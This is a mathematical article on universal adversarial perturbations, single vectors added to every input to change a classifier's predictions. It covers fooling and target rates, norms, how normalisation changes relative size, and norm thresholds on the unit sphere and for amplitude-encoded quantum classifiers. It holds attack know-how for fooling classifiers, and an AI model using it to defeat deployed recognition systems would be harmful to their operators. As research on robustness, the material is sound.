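# Universal adversarial perturbations and how large they must be relative to normalised inputs

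## Universal perturbations and how their size is measured

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single fixed vector that changes a classifier's prediction for most inputs when added to them. It often pushes different inputs towards the same class. An attacker computes the vector once and then only has to add it to each input. Most research concerns images, where the vector is a faint pattern laid over every picture, but the idea applies to any input that is a list of numbers. The threat depends on the vector's length relative to that of the inputs. A pattern one twentieth as strong as the picture may pass unnoticed, but one of equal strength obscures it.

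A classifier's input x is a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. The classifier assigns x to one of L classes, usually by computing a score f_k(x) for each class k and choosing the class with the highest score. These predictions divide the space into regions, one for each class, though a region may consist of several separate pieces. The decision boundary is the set of points where the prediction changes. Between classes i and j, it lies where f_i(x) = f_j(x) and no other score is higher. If the scores are linear functions of x, the boundaries are flat and each region is a convex polyhedron.

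An ordinary adversarial perturbation is a small vector chosen to move one particular input x across a classifier's decision boundary. The length of the shortest such perturbation is the distance from x to the boundary. For a two-class linear classifier that assigns the class by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b, this distance is |f(x)| / ‖w‖, and the shortest perturbation is parallel to w. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) extended the calculation to curved boundaries with an algorithm that approximates the boundary as flat, moves the input to that approximate boundary, and repeats both steps until the prediction changes. On the image classifier GoogLeNet, the perturbations it found averaged 0.19% of the length of the image vector.

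With a universal perturbation the attacker gives up the freedom to pick a new vector for each input. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, who discovered such vectors for classifiers of photographs, set two conditions. Write k(x) for the predicted class and draw x at random from the data. A vector v is universal if

- ‖v‖ ≤ ξ, and
- P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

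The number ξ is the maximum length of the perturbation, and δ is the share of inputs on which the attack may fail. The definition does not specify how small δ must be, and Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) remark in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* that there is no natural cutoff. The definition also does not use true labels, so a prediction that changes from wrong to right counts as a success for the attacker.

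The vector v can change the prediction for an input x only if it is at least as long as the distance from x to the nearest decision boundary. At least a share 1 − δ of the inputs must therefore lie within ‖v‖ of a boundary, which sets a lower limit on the length of v. In practice v usually has to be considerably longer than this limit, because the shortest paths to the boundary from different inputs point in different directions.

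### Fooling rate and target rate

Two quantities describe how well a universal perturbation works. The fooling rate is the share of inputs whose predicted class changes, which is the probability in the definition above. The target rate is the share of all perturbed inputs that the classifier assigns to a chosen target class. The two are easy to confuse, but a linear classifier with two classes shows how much they can differ.

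Suppose the score is again w·x + b, with w of length 1, and the scores of the data run from −3 to 3, half of them positive and half negative. Adding v raises every score by the same amount, w·v. If v is 3.1 times w, every score becomes positive, and the target rate for the positive class is 100%. The fooling rate is only 50%, because half the inputs were already in that class. Adding −v instead puts every input in the negative class and fools the other half.

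If a classifier predicts each of L classes equally often, a vector that sends every input to one class leaves 1/L of the predictions unchanged. Its fooling rate is therefore 1 − 1/L, which is 90% for ten classes and 99.9% for a thousand. If the classifier is linear, no vector can exceed this rate. Adding v changes the score of class k by w_k·v for every input. Let t be the class whose score rises most. Inputs already classified as t scored highest there, and t gains at least as much as any other class, so these inputs, 1/L of the total, stay in t.

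Curved or broken boundaries remove the ceiling. If data are spread evenly along a line that the classifier cuts into intervals of length 1, labelled alternately A and B, a shift of 1 swaps every label. The fooling rate is then 100%, but the target rate for either class is 50%, the same as with no perturbation. Park and colleagues note that even perturbations computed without a target generally push most inputs towards a common class, so trained image classifiers seem to behave more like the linear case than like this example.

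*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) avoids the 50% limit for two classes by changing the definition for part of its theory. It defines a universal *direction* as a vector v such that either x + v or x − v changes the prediction. One direction can fool a two-class linear classifier on every input, but the attacker has to choose the sign separately for each input. Bounds on universal directions therefore don't carry over to universal vectors.

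Published target rates also differ in which inputs they count. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) defines the rate over all inputs, and *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations* (Hirano and Takemoto, 2019) measures it that way. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) leaves out inputs that belong to the target class. On an accurate classifier with ten balanced classes, a perturbation of zero scores about 10% when all inputs are counted and about 0% when the target class is left out. A rate of 80% over all inputs corresponds to roughly 78% over the other classes, if the target class's own inputs are still classified correctly. With a thousand classes, the difference hardly matters.

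The definition of the fooling rate also varies. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on target recognition in radar images, defines it as the share of inputs classified correctly before the attack that are misclassified afterwards. The 2016 definition also counts inputs that move from one wrong class to another.

### Two ways to measure length

The length in the definition can be any of several norms. Two of them dominate. The Euclidean norm, ‖v‖₂, is ordinary length: the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. The maximum norm, ‖v‖∞, is the size of the largest single coordinate, so a limit of 10 lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 10. For a vector with d coordinates,

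‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖v‖∞.

The left side is an equality when only one coordinate is nonzero. For the right side, equality holds when all coordinates have the same absolute value. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) uses the right side to put perturbations under the two norms on a common scale. The gap between these two cases is wide in high dimensions. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so √d is about 388, and a limit of 10 in the maximum norm allows a Euclidean length of up to about 3,880.

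Neither number means much until one knows how long the inputs are. The relative size r of a perturbation is its Euclidean length divided by that of a typical input:

r = ‖v‖₂ / ‖x‖₂.

Hirano and Takemoto reported the size of their perturbations as r, a percentage of the average image's length. With pixel values from 0 to 255, the average length was 7,381 in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and 50,135 in ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in a thousand classes. Their ImageNet perturbation limits of 3,000 and 4,000 therefore correspond to r of about 6% and 8%.

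The 2016 experiments on ImageNet limited perturbations to 2,000 in the Euclidean norm and, separately, to 10 in the maximum norm. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared these limits with average image norms of about 50,000 and 250. Each limit is 4% of the corresponding average, but the two are not equally strict. A perturbation that uses the full 10 at every pixel has a Euclidean norm of 3,880, which is nearly 8% of the average image norm and about twice what the Euclidean limit permits.

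The "typical" length of an input can also be interpreted in different ways. The *DeepFool* figure of 0.19% is an average of ratios, with each perturbation divided by the length of its own image, whereas Hirano and Takemoto divided by the average length. If half the inputs have length 1 and half have length 3, then for a perturbation of length 1, averaging the ratios gives r = 0.67, while dividing by the average length gives r = 0.5. The two methods agree when all inputs have the same length. This is one reason theoretical work often assumes inputs of length 1, in which case r is the length of the perturbation.

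### Three operations called normalisation

"Normalised" inputs can mean any of three things. In scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, normalisation means dividing each input by its own length, so that the result has length 1. In PyTorch, the library behind many image classifiers, *Normalize* subtracts the mean of each colour channel and divides by the channel's standard deviation, which is better known as standardisation. Normalisation can also mean mapping each coordinate to a fixed range, usually 0 to 1. For 8-bit images, this means dividing pixel values by 255.

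scikit-learn's guide *Preprocessing data* applies all three to the same dataset, with rows (1, −1, 2), (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, −1). The results for the first row follow.

| Operation | Result | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, −1, 2) | 2.45 |
| Rescaling to length 1 | (0.40, −0.40, 0.81) | 1 |
| Standardisation of each column | (0, −1.22, 1.33) | 1.81 |
| Mapping each column to [0, 1] | (0.5, 0, 1) | 1.12 |

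Only the first operation gives all inputs the same length. Dividing pixels by 255 shrinks the image and the perturbation by the same factor, so the relative size r does not change, and the limit of 10 becomes 10/255. Standardisation does change r, because subtracting the mean changes the length of the input but not that of the perturbation. Suppose pixels between 0 and 1 have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25, and a perturbation adds or subtracts 0.04 at every pixel. The root-mean-square pixel value is 0.56, so r is about 7%. After standardisation, the perturbation is 0.16 at every pixel and the root-mean-square input is 1, so r is 16%, even though the attack and the classifier's output are the same.

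### Before or after

Whether the attacker adds the vector before or after normalisation makes little difference if all inputs are normalised in the same way. With a fixed mean and standard deviation σ, adding v to the raw input is the same as adding v/σ to the standardised one, so a vector that is universal in one space is also universal in the other. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), a study of classifiers that read financial data drawn as images, sets its limit ε on raw pixels in the maximum norm and converts it to ε/σ when the attack works on standardised inputs.

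Rescaling is different because it divides each input by that input's own length. An input of length s can be written as s·u, where u has length 1. If the attacker adds v before rescaling, the sum is s·(u + v/s), and rescaling keeps only the direction of u + v/s. The size of v relative to the input is therefore ‖v‖/s, so the same v moves short inputs more than long ones.

If the attacker adds v after rescaling, v has the same size relative to every input, but u + v will generally no longer have length 1. Either the classifier accepts an input unlike any it would otherwise receive, or the system rescales a second time. If it rescales again, a long v works well, because the direction of u + v approaches that of v as v grows, whatever u was. Rescaling is unavoidable in quantum classifiers that use amplitude encoding, which loads a vector into a quantum state as its amplitudes and forces it to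 length 1. *Generating Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Quantum Classifiers* (2024) describes an attack that exploits this step.

Standardisation can also depend on the input. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that helps operators at CERN's Large Hadron Collider align the crystals that steer stray particles out of the beam. The network reads short windows of radiation measurements. The software standardises each window with that window's own mean and standard deviation, so every genuine input has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Changing a single entry by any amount shifts the mean, so no real signal could have produced the result. Fink and colleagues used this to prove that a maximum-norm limit around a standardised window, however small, always allows impossible inputs.

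The error this causes can be large. The researchers counted how often attacks on 296 test windows failed to find a perturbation that changed the prediction. An attack that froze each window's mean and standard deviation at their original values appeared to fail on 77.7% of windows, but this rose to 86.8% when the researchers ran the perturbations it found through the real software. A cruder attack, which perturbed the standardised numbers directly, appeared to fail on only 9.5% of windows, and the same check raised this to 76.7%. Normalisation explains only part of that second gap, because the cruder attack also ignored zero-padding in the input and the researchers' model of sensor noise. These perturbations were specific to single windows, but a universal vector would face the same constraint, so a relative size measured after normalisation may describe an attack that can't be carried out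 on the raw signal.

For inputs of length 1, the norm threshold is the relative size r above which one vector can send a stated share of the inputs to the target class. The problem is to find how large r must be to move all the inputs, and how much smaller it can be if moving most is enough. The main theorem in *Generating Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Quantum Classifiers* concerns moving all inputs with perturbations of length greater than 1, which are longer than the inputs. The ImageNet experiments of 2016 changed most predictions with perturbations limited to a relative Euclidean size of 4%, a factor of 25 below length 1. However, they counted any changed prediction, not only changes to one target class, and did not rescale the images to length 1.

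## Adding one vector to inputs of unit length

Suppose every input x has length 1, so that the inputs lie on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 around the origin in d-dimensional space. (Data that also fill the inside of the ball behave differently, because short inputs are easier to turn.) An attacker adds the same vector p, of length r, to every input, and the system rescales each sum before classifying it. The classifier then receives

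y = (x + p) / ‖x + p‖.

The vectors x, p and y all lie in one plane, so plane geometry is enough to find y, whatever d is. Let θ be the angle between x and p, and write t = cos θ. The sum x + p has length √(1 + 2rt + r²), and the angle φ between y and p satisfies

cos φ = (r + t) / √(1 + 2rt + r²).

For example, an input perpendicular to p has t = 0. If r = 0.5, then cos φ = 0.447, so the angle between the input and p falls from 90° to 63°.

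### Perturbations shorter than the inputs

Adding p to every input shifts the whole sphere, moving its centre from the origin to p. Rescaling then moves each shifted point along its ray from the origin until its distance from the origin is 1. If r, the length of p, is below 1, the origin is still inside the shifted sphere, and every ray from the origin crosses that sphere exactly once. Each direction y therefore comes from exactly one input x, so the map from x to y is one-to-one and onto.

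It follows that no vector shorter than 1 can send every point of the sphere to the target class unless the classifier already assigned them all to it. However irregular the decision boundaries, if any part of the sphere belongs to another class, some perturbed inputs will land in that part. The input pointing directly away from p, for example, always keeps its class, because adding p shortens it to length 1 − r and rescaling restores it exactly.

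The map is onto, so it reaches every point, but the share of inputs that survive in this way can be minute. Around that opposite point the sums have length close to 1 − r, so rescaling stretches distances by a factor of about 1/(1 − r). A small patch there receives its inputs from a patch with only about (1 − r)^(d−1) times its area. For r = 0.05 and d = 784, the number of pixels in a 28 by 28 greyscale image, this area ratio is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

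There is also a limit on how far an input can turn. In the triangle with sides x, p and x + p, the law of sines gives

sin(angle between x and y) = r · sin φ.

Since sin φ is at most 1, adding p turns an input by at most arcsin r, which is 2.9° for r = 0.05, 5.7° for r = 0.1 and 30° for r = 0.5. An input whose angle to every decision boundary is larger than this keeps its class whichever way p points.

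### Perturbations longer than the inputs

At r = 1 the shifted sphere passes through the origin, because the input −p gives a sum of zero. That sum has no direction, so it can't be rescaled to unit length. Every other input ends up at half its original angle from p, which is always less than 90°.

When r exceeds 1, the origin is outside the shifted sphere, and only rays within a cone around p meet the sphere. By the same law of sines, sin φ is the sine of the turn divided by r, so it is at most 1/r. All the results therefore lie in a spherical cap, which consists of the points on the unit sphere whose angle from p is at most arcsin(1/r). This maximum angle is 45° at r = √2, 30° at r = 2 and 5.7° at r = 10.

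*Generating Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Quantum Classifiers* gives the same result as a straight-line distance. One of its lemmas shows that y is at most √(2 − 2√(1 − 1/r²)) from the unit vector p/r. This bound is the distance from the centre of the cap to its edge. The proof minimises cos φ over the inputs, and the minimum occurs at t = −1/r, where the input turns by exactly 90°. The paper's theorem on quantum classifiers combines this cap with a limit on how fast such a classifier's output can change.

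If the target class contains the whole cap, it receives every input. The converse is true as well. Every point of the cap is the result for at least one input, so if any part of the cap belongs to another class, some inputs land there. Suppose the direction of p lies inside the target class, at an angle α of less than 90° from the nearest decision boundary. Every input then reaches the target class once

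r > 1 / sin α.

The attacker does best by aiming p at the centre of the widest cap that fits inside the target class. If that cap has an angle of 80°, r = 1.02 is enough. At 30° p must be twice as long as the inputs, and at 5° more than eleven times as long.

### Random directions are nearly perpendicular

These limits come from the worst-case inputs on the sphere, such as those pointing away from p. In high dimensions such inputs are extremely rare, because almost every direction is close to perpendicular to p.

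A short calculation explains this. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) use it in *Mathematics of Data Science* to show that a sphere in high dimensions concentrates near its equator. If x is a random point on the unit sphere, the squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square has an average of 1/d. If the first axis points along p, the first coordinate is t, so t is typically around 1/√d in size. For d = 784 this is 1/28, or 0.036, which corresponds to an angle 2° away from a right angle. Larger values quickly become improbable. For large d, the chance that t exceeds √(ρ/d) in size is at most e^(−ρ/3).

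Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the exact distribution of the angle θ between two random directions. Its density is proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2). In three dimensions the density is proportional to sin θ, so 29% of directions lie within 45° of the line through p. In 784 dimensions the exponent is 782, and the density at 80° is about six millionths of that at 90°. They also show that the deviation from 90°, multiplied by √(d − 2), approaches a standard normal distribution as d grows. For d = 784 the standard deviation is about 2°, so 95% of directions are between 86° and 94° from p.

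An experiment by Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, shows how strong the effect is. They drew 10,000 random points from the unit sphere in 500 dimensions, which makes about 50 million pairs. The closest two points were 1.25 apart, an angle of 77°, compared with 1.41 for perpendicular points.

An input perpendicular to p turns by arctan r, so this is roughly what happens to a typical input:

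| r | Typical turn | Typical angle from p afterwards | Largest angle from p afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.9° | 87.1° | 180° |
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 84.3° | 180° |
| 0.5 | 26.6° | 63.4° | 180° |
| 1 | 45° | 45° | just under 90° |
| √2 | 54.7° | 35.3° | 45° |
| 2 | 63.4° | 26.6° | 30° |

The last column changes abruptly at r = 1, while the typical angle changes smoothly. The value r = 1 still matters for typical inputs, because above it every input except p/r, which never moves, ends nearer in angle to p than to where it started. The cosine of the angle from y to p has numerator r + t, and the cosine of the angle from y to x has numerator 1 + rt, with the same denominator. The first numerator minus the second is (r − 1)(1 − t), which for t below 1 is positive exactly when r is above 1.

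The table also shows how much a long perturbation changes the inputs. For d = 784, less than one part in 10¹⁰⁰ of the sphere lies within 45° of p, yet at r = √2 every input ends up in that region.

### Two classes with a flat boundary

How much a short perturbation can change the predictions depends on the classifier. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over the unit sphere and a linear classifier predicts the positive class when w·x is above 0, where w has length 1. The decision boundary on the sphere is then the equator perpendicular to w, and each class has half the inputs before the perturbation is added. Rescaling the perturbed inputs to unit length doesn't change the sign of w·x, so it doesn't affect the predictions.

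The attacker wants to send inputs to the positive class. The best vector of a given length points along w. With p = r·w, every score rises by r, and the target rate is the share of inputs with w·x > −r. The score w·x is a single coordinate of a random point on the sphere, so it's approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√d. Hence

target rate ≈ Φ(r√d),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. That a coordinate multiplied by √d tends to a normal distribution is a classical result, the Maxwell–Poincaré–Borel lemma, which *An Exponential Concentration Inequality for the Components of a Uniform Random Vector* (2025) states for any fixed number of coordinates. Dümbgen, Samworth and Wellner (2019), in *Bounding distributional errors via density ratios*, bound the error for finite d. For one coordinate and d = 784, their bound puts the approximation within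 0.2 percentage points of the true target rate.

| r | Target rate (d = 784) | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 61% | 11% |
| 0.02 | 71% | 21% |
| 0.05 | 92% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 49.7% |

A perturbation one twentieth as long as the inputs thus puts 92% of them in one class. Inputs lie about 2° from the equator on average, and this perturbation turns a typical input 2.9° towards w, which moves most of the negative half across the equator. The fooling rate approaches its ceiling of 50%.

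Moving every point on the sphere still requires r above 1, because the input −w has a score of −1. Only a tiny fraction of inputs need most of that length. *Poincaré Inequalities and Normal Approximation for Weighted Sums* (2020) gives the exact density of a coordinate s, which is proportional to (1 − s²)^((d−3)/2). By that formula, fewer than one input in 10⁵⁰ has a score below −0.5, so a perturbation with r = 0.5 moves every input in any practical sample. A much smaller r is enough for a dataset of realistic size. If 10,000 inputs are drawn at random and r is 0.15, the expected number left in the negative class is about 0.1.

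The length needed for a given target rate falls as 1/√d. A target rate of 92% requires r = 0.14 in 100 dimensions and r = 0.0036 in the 150,528 dimensions of a 224-by-224 colour image. The second figure shows that high dimension alone can make a universal perturbation very short, but it does not predict the length needed for image classifiers, because photographs are far from evenly spread over a sphere.

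The attacker needs the right direction. A random vector of length r is nearly perpendicular to w and typically changes the scores by only about r/√d, as often downwards as upwards. A random vector would typically need a length of 1.4 to match the effect of a vector of length 0.05 along w, which is 28 times as long. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note the same factor of √d when they compare random noise with their universal directions.

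### One vector for all, or one for each

Several theorems show that on a high-dimensional sphere, nearly every input is close to some input of another class. The perturbation can differ for each input, so these theorems don't prove that short universal perturbations always exist.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) argues from the isoperimetric inequality, which in its classical form states that a sphere has the least surface area of any shape with the same volume. A version for the surface of a high-dimensional sphere implies that almost all points are close to any region that is not too small. Gilmer and colleagues calculate that if a classifier gets a share μ of the sphere wrong, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d. For μ = 1% and d = 784, this is 0.083. The average distance is greatest when the errors form a single cap, and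 even a cap covering 1% of the sphere extends almost to the equator.

For a target class shaped like that cap, a short universal vector does exist, because every input can move in the same direction, towards the cap's centre. At r = 0.13, the target rate rises from 1% to about 92%. To move every point into the class, r must exceed 1/sin α, which is 1.003 for α = 85°. This threshold is almost the same as for a hemisphere, which is fifty times larger, but the length needed to bring 92% of inputs into the class is 0.13 instead of 0.05.

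If the same 1% is instead split into many tiny patches scattered at random over the sphere, the average input is closer to the target class than before, so an attacker who tailors the perturbation to each input has an easier job. But a universal perturbation achieves almost nothing, because about 1% of the inputs lie in the patches both before and after it moves them. The nearest patch is in a different direction for each input, and no single vector can point to all of them. Whether a short universal vector exists therefore depends on how well those directions agree, which the isoperimetric theorems don't address.

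Even for the linear classifier, where the directions agree apart from their sign, a single vector fools fewer inputs than separate vectors of the same length. An attacker with a separate vector for each input can change every prediction whose score is between −r and r. At r = 0.05 that is 84% of inputs, twice the fooling rate of the universal vector, which works on only one side of the boundary. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, prove a general bound for data generated from a normal distribution. If the data are themselves normal, with typical length √d, and no class has more than half of them, then perturbations of length 2 can change the prediction for more than 80% of inputs. Relative to the inputs, that length is r = 0.07 for d = 784. The bound is exact when the boundary is flat, so a linear classifier is as robust as possible against perturbations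 tailored to each input, but one short vector can still move most inputs to one side of its boundary.

### Classes built around perpendicular prototypes

The evenly spread inputs in the linear example are concentrated near the decision boundary, whereas the data for a useful classifier would normally lie some distance from it. For the linear classifier, the target rate at relative size r is the share of inputs with scores above −r. If half the inputs had a score of 0.5 and the other half −0.5, the target rate would stay at 50% until r reached 0.5, and then jump to 100%.

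The same thing happens with more classes. Let each of K classes be represented by a unit vector, its prototype, and let the prototypes e₁, …, e_K be perpendicular to one another. The classifier assigns an input x to the class with the nearest prototype. Because the prototypes have equal length, this is the class with the largest product e_k·x, so rescaling x makes no difference here either. Suppose for now that every input equals one of the prototypes, with equal numbers in each class.

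The attacker wants to send all the inputs to class 1. Write p_k for the component of p along e_k. An input from class j has a score of 1 + p_j for its own class and p₁ for the target, so the attack succeeds on it if

p₁ > 1 + p_j.

Adding a multiple of e₁ alone would work, but only for r above 1. It's cheaper to lower the other scores as well. If p₁ = a, each other component must be just below a − 1, and the squared length of p is then about a² + (K − 1)(1 − a)². This is smallest at a = (K − 1)/K, which gives the norm threshold

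r > √((K − 1)/K).

The threshold is 0.71 for two classes, 0.95 for ten, and 0.9995 for a thousand. The best vector points from the average of all the prototypes to the prototype of the target class.

Here, moving most of the inputs to the target class takes a vector almost as long as moving all of them. The same calculation, with only m components lowered, shows that moving the inputs of m other classes requires r above √(m/(m + 1)). With ten classes, the target rate stays at 10% until r reaches 0.71, then rises to 60% at 0.91 and 100% at 0.95. In the linear example, the target rate was already 92% at r = 0.05, but moving the remaining points required r above 1.

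These perturbations are long mainly because the prototypes are far from the decision boundaries, not because one vector has to work for all of them. Each prototype is 1/√2, or 0.71, from the nearest boundary, so even a perturbation tailored to one prototype has to be that long. For ten classes, the universal vector is only 1.34 times as long as the tailored ones, and the ratio never exceeds √2 for any number of classes. This is far better for the attacker than the general guarantee for linear classifiers in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show that some universal perturbation has a length of at most √(e(L − 1))/δ times the distance to the boundary, where L is the number of classes, δ is the share of inputs on which it may fail and e ≈ 2.718. With ten classes and δ = 10%, this limit is 49 times the distance. Their proof picks the vector at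 random among the directions that affect the classifier's output, whereas the prototype calculation uses the best one.

Inputs that coincide with their prototypes are an extreme case. Suppose instead that an input from class j is

x = c·e_j + √(1 − c²)·n,

where n is a unit vector perpendicular to all the prototypes and can differ from one input to the next. The input still has length 1, but only the part c·e_j affects the prediction. All the score gaps shrink by the factor c, and so does the norm threshold, which becomes c·√((K − 1)/K). With ten classes and c = 0.1, a perturbation with r just above 0.095 sends every such input to the target class. The classifier is accurate on all of them before the attack.

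Moving every point on the sphere still requires r to be at least 1, but these inputs occupy only part of the sphere and don't include the points that a shorter vector can't move. The norm threshold for the whole sphere is close to 1 whenever the target class contains a cap that is nearly a hemisphere. For most inputs, or for all the inputs in a particular dataset, the threshold in these examples ranges from a few hundredths to nearly 1, depending on the margin between the classes and how widely the inputs are spread around it.

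## Quantum classifiers: when one added vector decides every prediction

A quantum classifier that uses amplitude encoding has to rescale each input to length 1, because a quantum state is a vector of length 1. The classifier's class probabilities are quadratic functions of that vector, which limits the shape of the decision boundaries enough that a norm threshold for the added vector can be calculated from a few measured probabilities.

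### From a list of numbers to a prediction

A quantum computer stores information in qubits. *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (Razavi-Far, Meymani and colleagues, 2026) describes the state of one qubit by two complex numbers, the amplitudes α and β. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², so |α|² + |β|² = 1. A system of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for each string of n bits, so three qubits have eight. The squared sizes of the amplitudes are the probabilities of the possible outcomes and add up to 1, so the state is a vector of length 1 in 2ⁿ dimensions.

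Amplitude encoding uses the coordinates of the input as amplitudes. The software pads the input with zeros until the number of coordinates d is a power of two, divides it by its Euclidean norm, and prepares the corresponding state. A 16 by 16 image has 256 pixels and fits into eight qubits. The drawback is that loading an arbitrary vector into n qubits takes time of order 2ⁿ, as Schuld (2021) notes in *Supervised quantum machine learning models are kernel methods*.

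The classifier then applies a sequence of gates, which are linear operations that preserve length, much like rotations. Some gates have adjustable angles, and training tunes these so that the final measurement tends to give the right class. Let V be the combined linear map from the encoded input to the state just before measurement, including any extra qubits used for readout. Let Π_c be the operation that keeps the amplitudes of outcomes standing for class c and sets the rest to zero. The probability of class c is then

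P_c(x) = ‖Π_c V x‖² = xᵀ M_c x, where M_c = V†Π_c V

and V† is the conjugate transpose of V. For real inputs only the real part of M_c matters, and that part is a symmetric matrix. The computer runs the circuit many times to estimate these probabilities and predicts the most probable class.

The score gap between classes c and k is the difference between their probabilities:

P_c(x) − P_k(x) = xᵀOx, where O = M_c − M_k.

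Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, xᵀOx is between −1 and 1 for every x of length 1. All eigenvalues of O are therefore between −1 and 1, and |xᵀOy| is at most 1 for any two vectors x and y of length 1.

Replacing x with −x does not change xᵀOx, so the classifier always puts x and −x in the same class. Plain amplitude encoding therefore cannot produce the linear classifier from the earlier examples, which puts them in opposite classes.

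### Theorem 1: a long enough vector decides everything

Let p be the added vector, r its length and p̂ = p/r its direction. Suppose the classifier assigns p̂ to class c, with a score gap of m over the runner-up. Theorem 1 of *Generating Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Quantum Classifiers* guarantees that every input of length 1 goes to class c if

r ≥ 2 / (ε_c √(4 − ε_c²)), where ε_c = √(1 + m/(2d)) − 1.

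The theorem assumes amplitude encoding and a noiseless circuit. An attacker can apply it by scaling up any input that the classifier assigns to the target class.

The proof first bounds how much a change in the input can change a class probability. Let x and y be inputs of length 1 that are a distance ε apart, and write y = x + δ. The probability of class c changes by xᵀM_cδ + δᵀM_cx + δᵀM_cδ. This is at most λ(2ε + ε²), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of M_c. The paper replaces λ with the sum of all the eigenvalues, which is at most d, so its bound is d(2ε + ε²).

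When r is above 1, every rescaled input lies in a spherical cap around p̂. At a point in the cap at distance ε from p̂, the probability of class c can be lower than at p̂ by up to d(2ε + ε²), and a rival class's probability can be higher by up to the same amount. Class c still wins if 2d(2ε + ε²) ≤ m, or equivalently if ε ≤ ε_c. A large enough r places the whole cap within ε_c of p̂.

In geometric terms, this is the earlier rule r > 1/sin α, where α is the angle from p̂ to the nearest decision boundary. Two points on the unit sphere a distance ε_c apart are separated by an angle α_c, where ε_c = 2 sin(α_c/2), and the theorem's threshold equals 1/sin α_c. The true boundary's location is unknown, so the proof uses α_c, an angle within which no boundary can lie.

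That angle is very small. For large d, ε_c is about m/(4d), so the threshold is about 4d/m. With 256 pixels and the largest possible gap, m = 1, the angle is 0.06° and p must be 1,024 times as long as the inputs. At least one coordinate of such a vector is 64 or more, while no coordinate of a unit-length input exceeds 1. The theorem also does not account for clipping. The paper's experiments clip pixels to the range from 0 to 1 after the attack, which would shrink such a vector.

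The factor d is avoidable. Since xᵀM_cx is a probability, the largest eigenvalue of M_c can't exceed 1. Replacing d with 1 leaves the rest of the proof unchanged and gives a threshold of 4.5 for m = 1 in any number of dimensions.

### Theorem 2: conditions for shorter vectors

Theorem 2 concerns a single input x when the length of the perturbation is limited. Write t = p̂·x for the cosine of the angle between the input and the perturbation, and δ for the length. The classifier assigns the perturbed input to class c if any one of these conditions holds:

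- δ ≥ 2/(ε_c √(4 − ε_c²)), the threshold of Theorem 1;
- δ is at least 1 but below that threshold, and either t ≤ t₁ or t ≥ t₂;
- δ < 1 and t ≥ t₂.

Here t₁ ≤ t₂ are the solutions of

t² + 2δε′t + ε′(δ² + 1) − 1 = 0, where ε′ = ε_c² − ε_c⁴/4.

The theorem states the limit as ‖p‖ ≤ δ, but the proof sets ‖p‖ = δ. The equality is the right reading, because the inequality would allow p to be almost zero and change nothing.

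The proof expresses the distance from the rescaled input to p̂ as a function of t and finds when it is at most ε_c. For δ below 1, the distance falls steadily as t rises, so only inputs close enough to p̂ qualify. For δ above 1, the distance is greatest at t = −1/δ and falls to zero at both t = −1 and t = 1. Inputs at t = −1 qualify because an input pointing exactly away from p cancels only part of it, and the remainder still points along p.

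Because ε_c is so small, the guarantee covers hardly any inputs. For d = 256, m = 1 and δ = 0.5, an input has to be within about 0.08° of p̂.

Both theorems give sufficient conditions, so an input that doesn't meet them may still be classified as c. A shorter or different vector may also work just as well, as the paper stresses.

### A direct calculation

Expanding the quadratic form gives much lower thresholds. Rescaling divides the form by a positive number, so the sign of the score gap doesn't depend on it, and it is enough to look at

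(x + p)ᵀO(x + p) = xᵀOx + 2r·xᵀOp̂ + r²m.

The first term is at least −1 and the second at least −2r. The sum is therefore positive for every input once r²m − 2r − 1 is positive, which means

r > (1 + √(1 + m)) / m.

With several classes, the argument applies to each rival class, and m is the gap between the top class and the runner-up at p̂. The threshold doesn't depend on d. It is 2.41 for m = 1 and about 10.5 for m = 0.2.

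For m = 1 even 2.41 is too cautious, because the two worst cases can't occur together. A gap of 1 makes p̂ an eigenvector of O with eigenvalue 1. An input with xᵀOx = −1 is an eigenvector with eigenvalue −1, so it is perpendicular to p̂ and its cross term is zero. In general, an input with p̂·x = t has xᵀOx of at least 2t² − 1 and a cross term of exactly 2rt. The sum is then at least

2t² − 1 + 2rt + r².

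This is lowest at t = −r/2, where it equals r²/2 − 1, so r > √2 is enough. (At r = √2, the cap around p extends to 45°.) If neither p nor the inputs have negative pixels, t can't be negative, so r > 1 is enough.

The 45° angle also improves Theorem 2. Substituting ε′ = sin² 45° = ½, m = 1 and δ = 0.5 into its equation gives t₂ = 0.41, so every input within 66° of p̂ is certain to reach class c, instead of only those within 0.08°.

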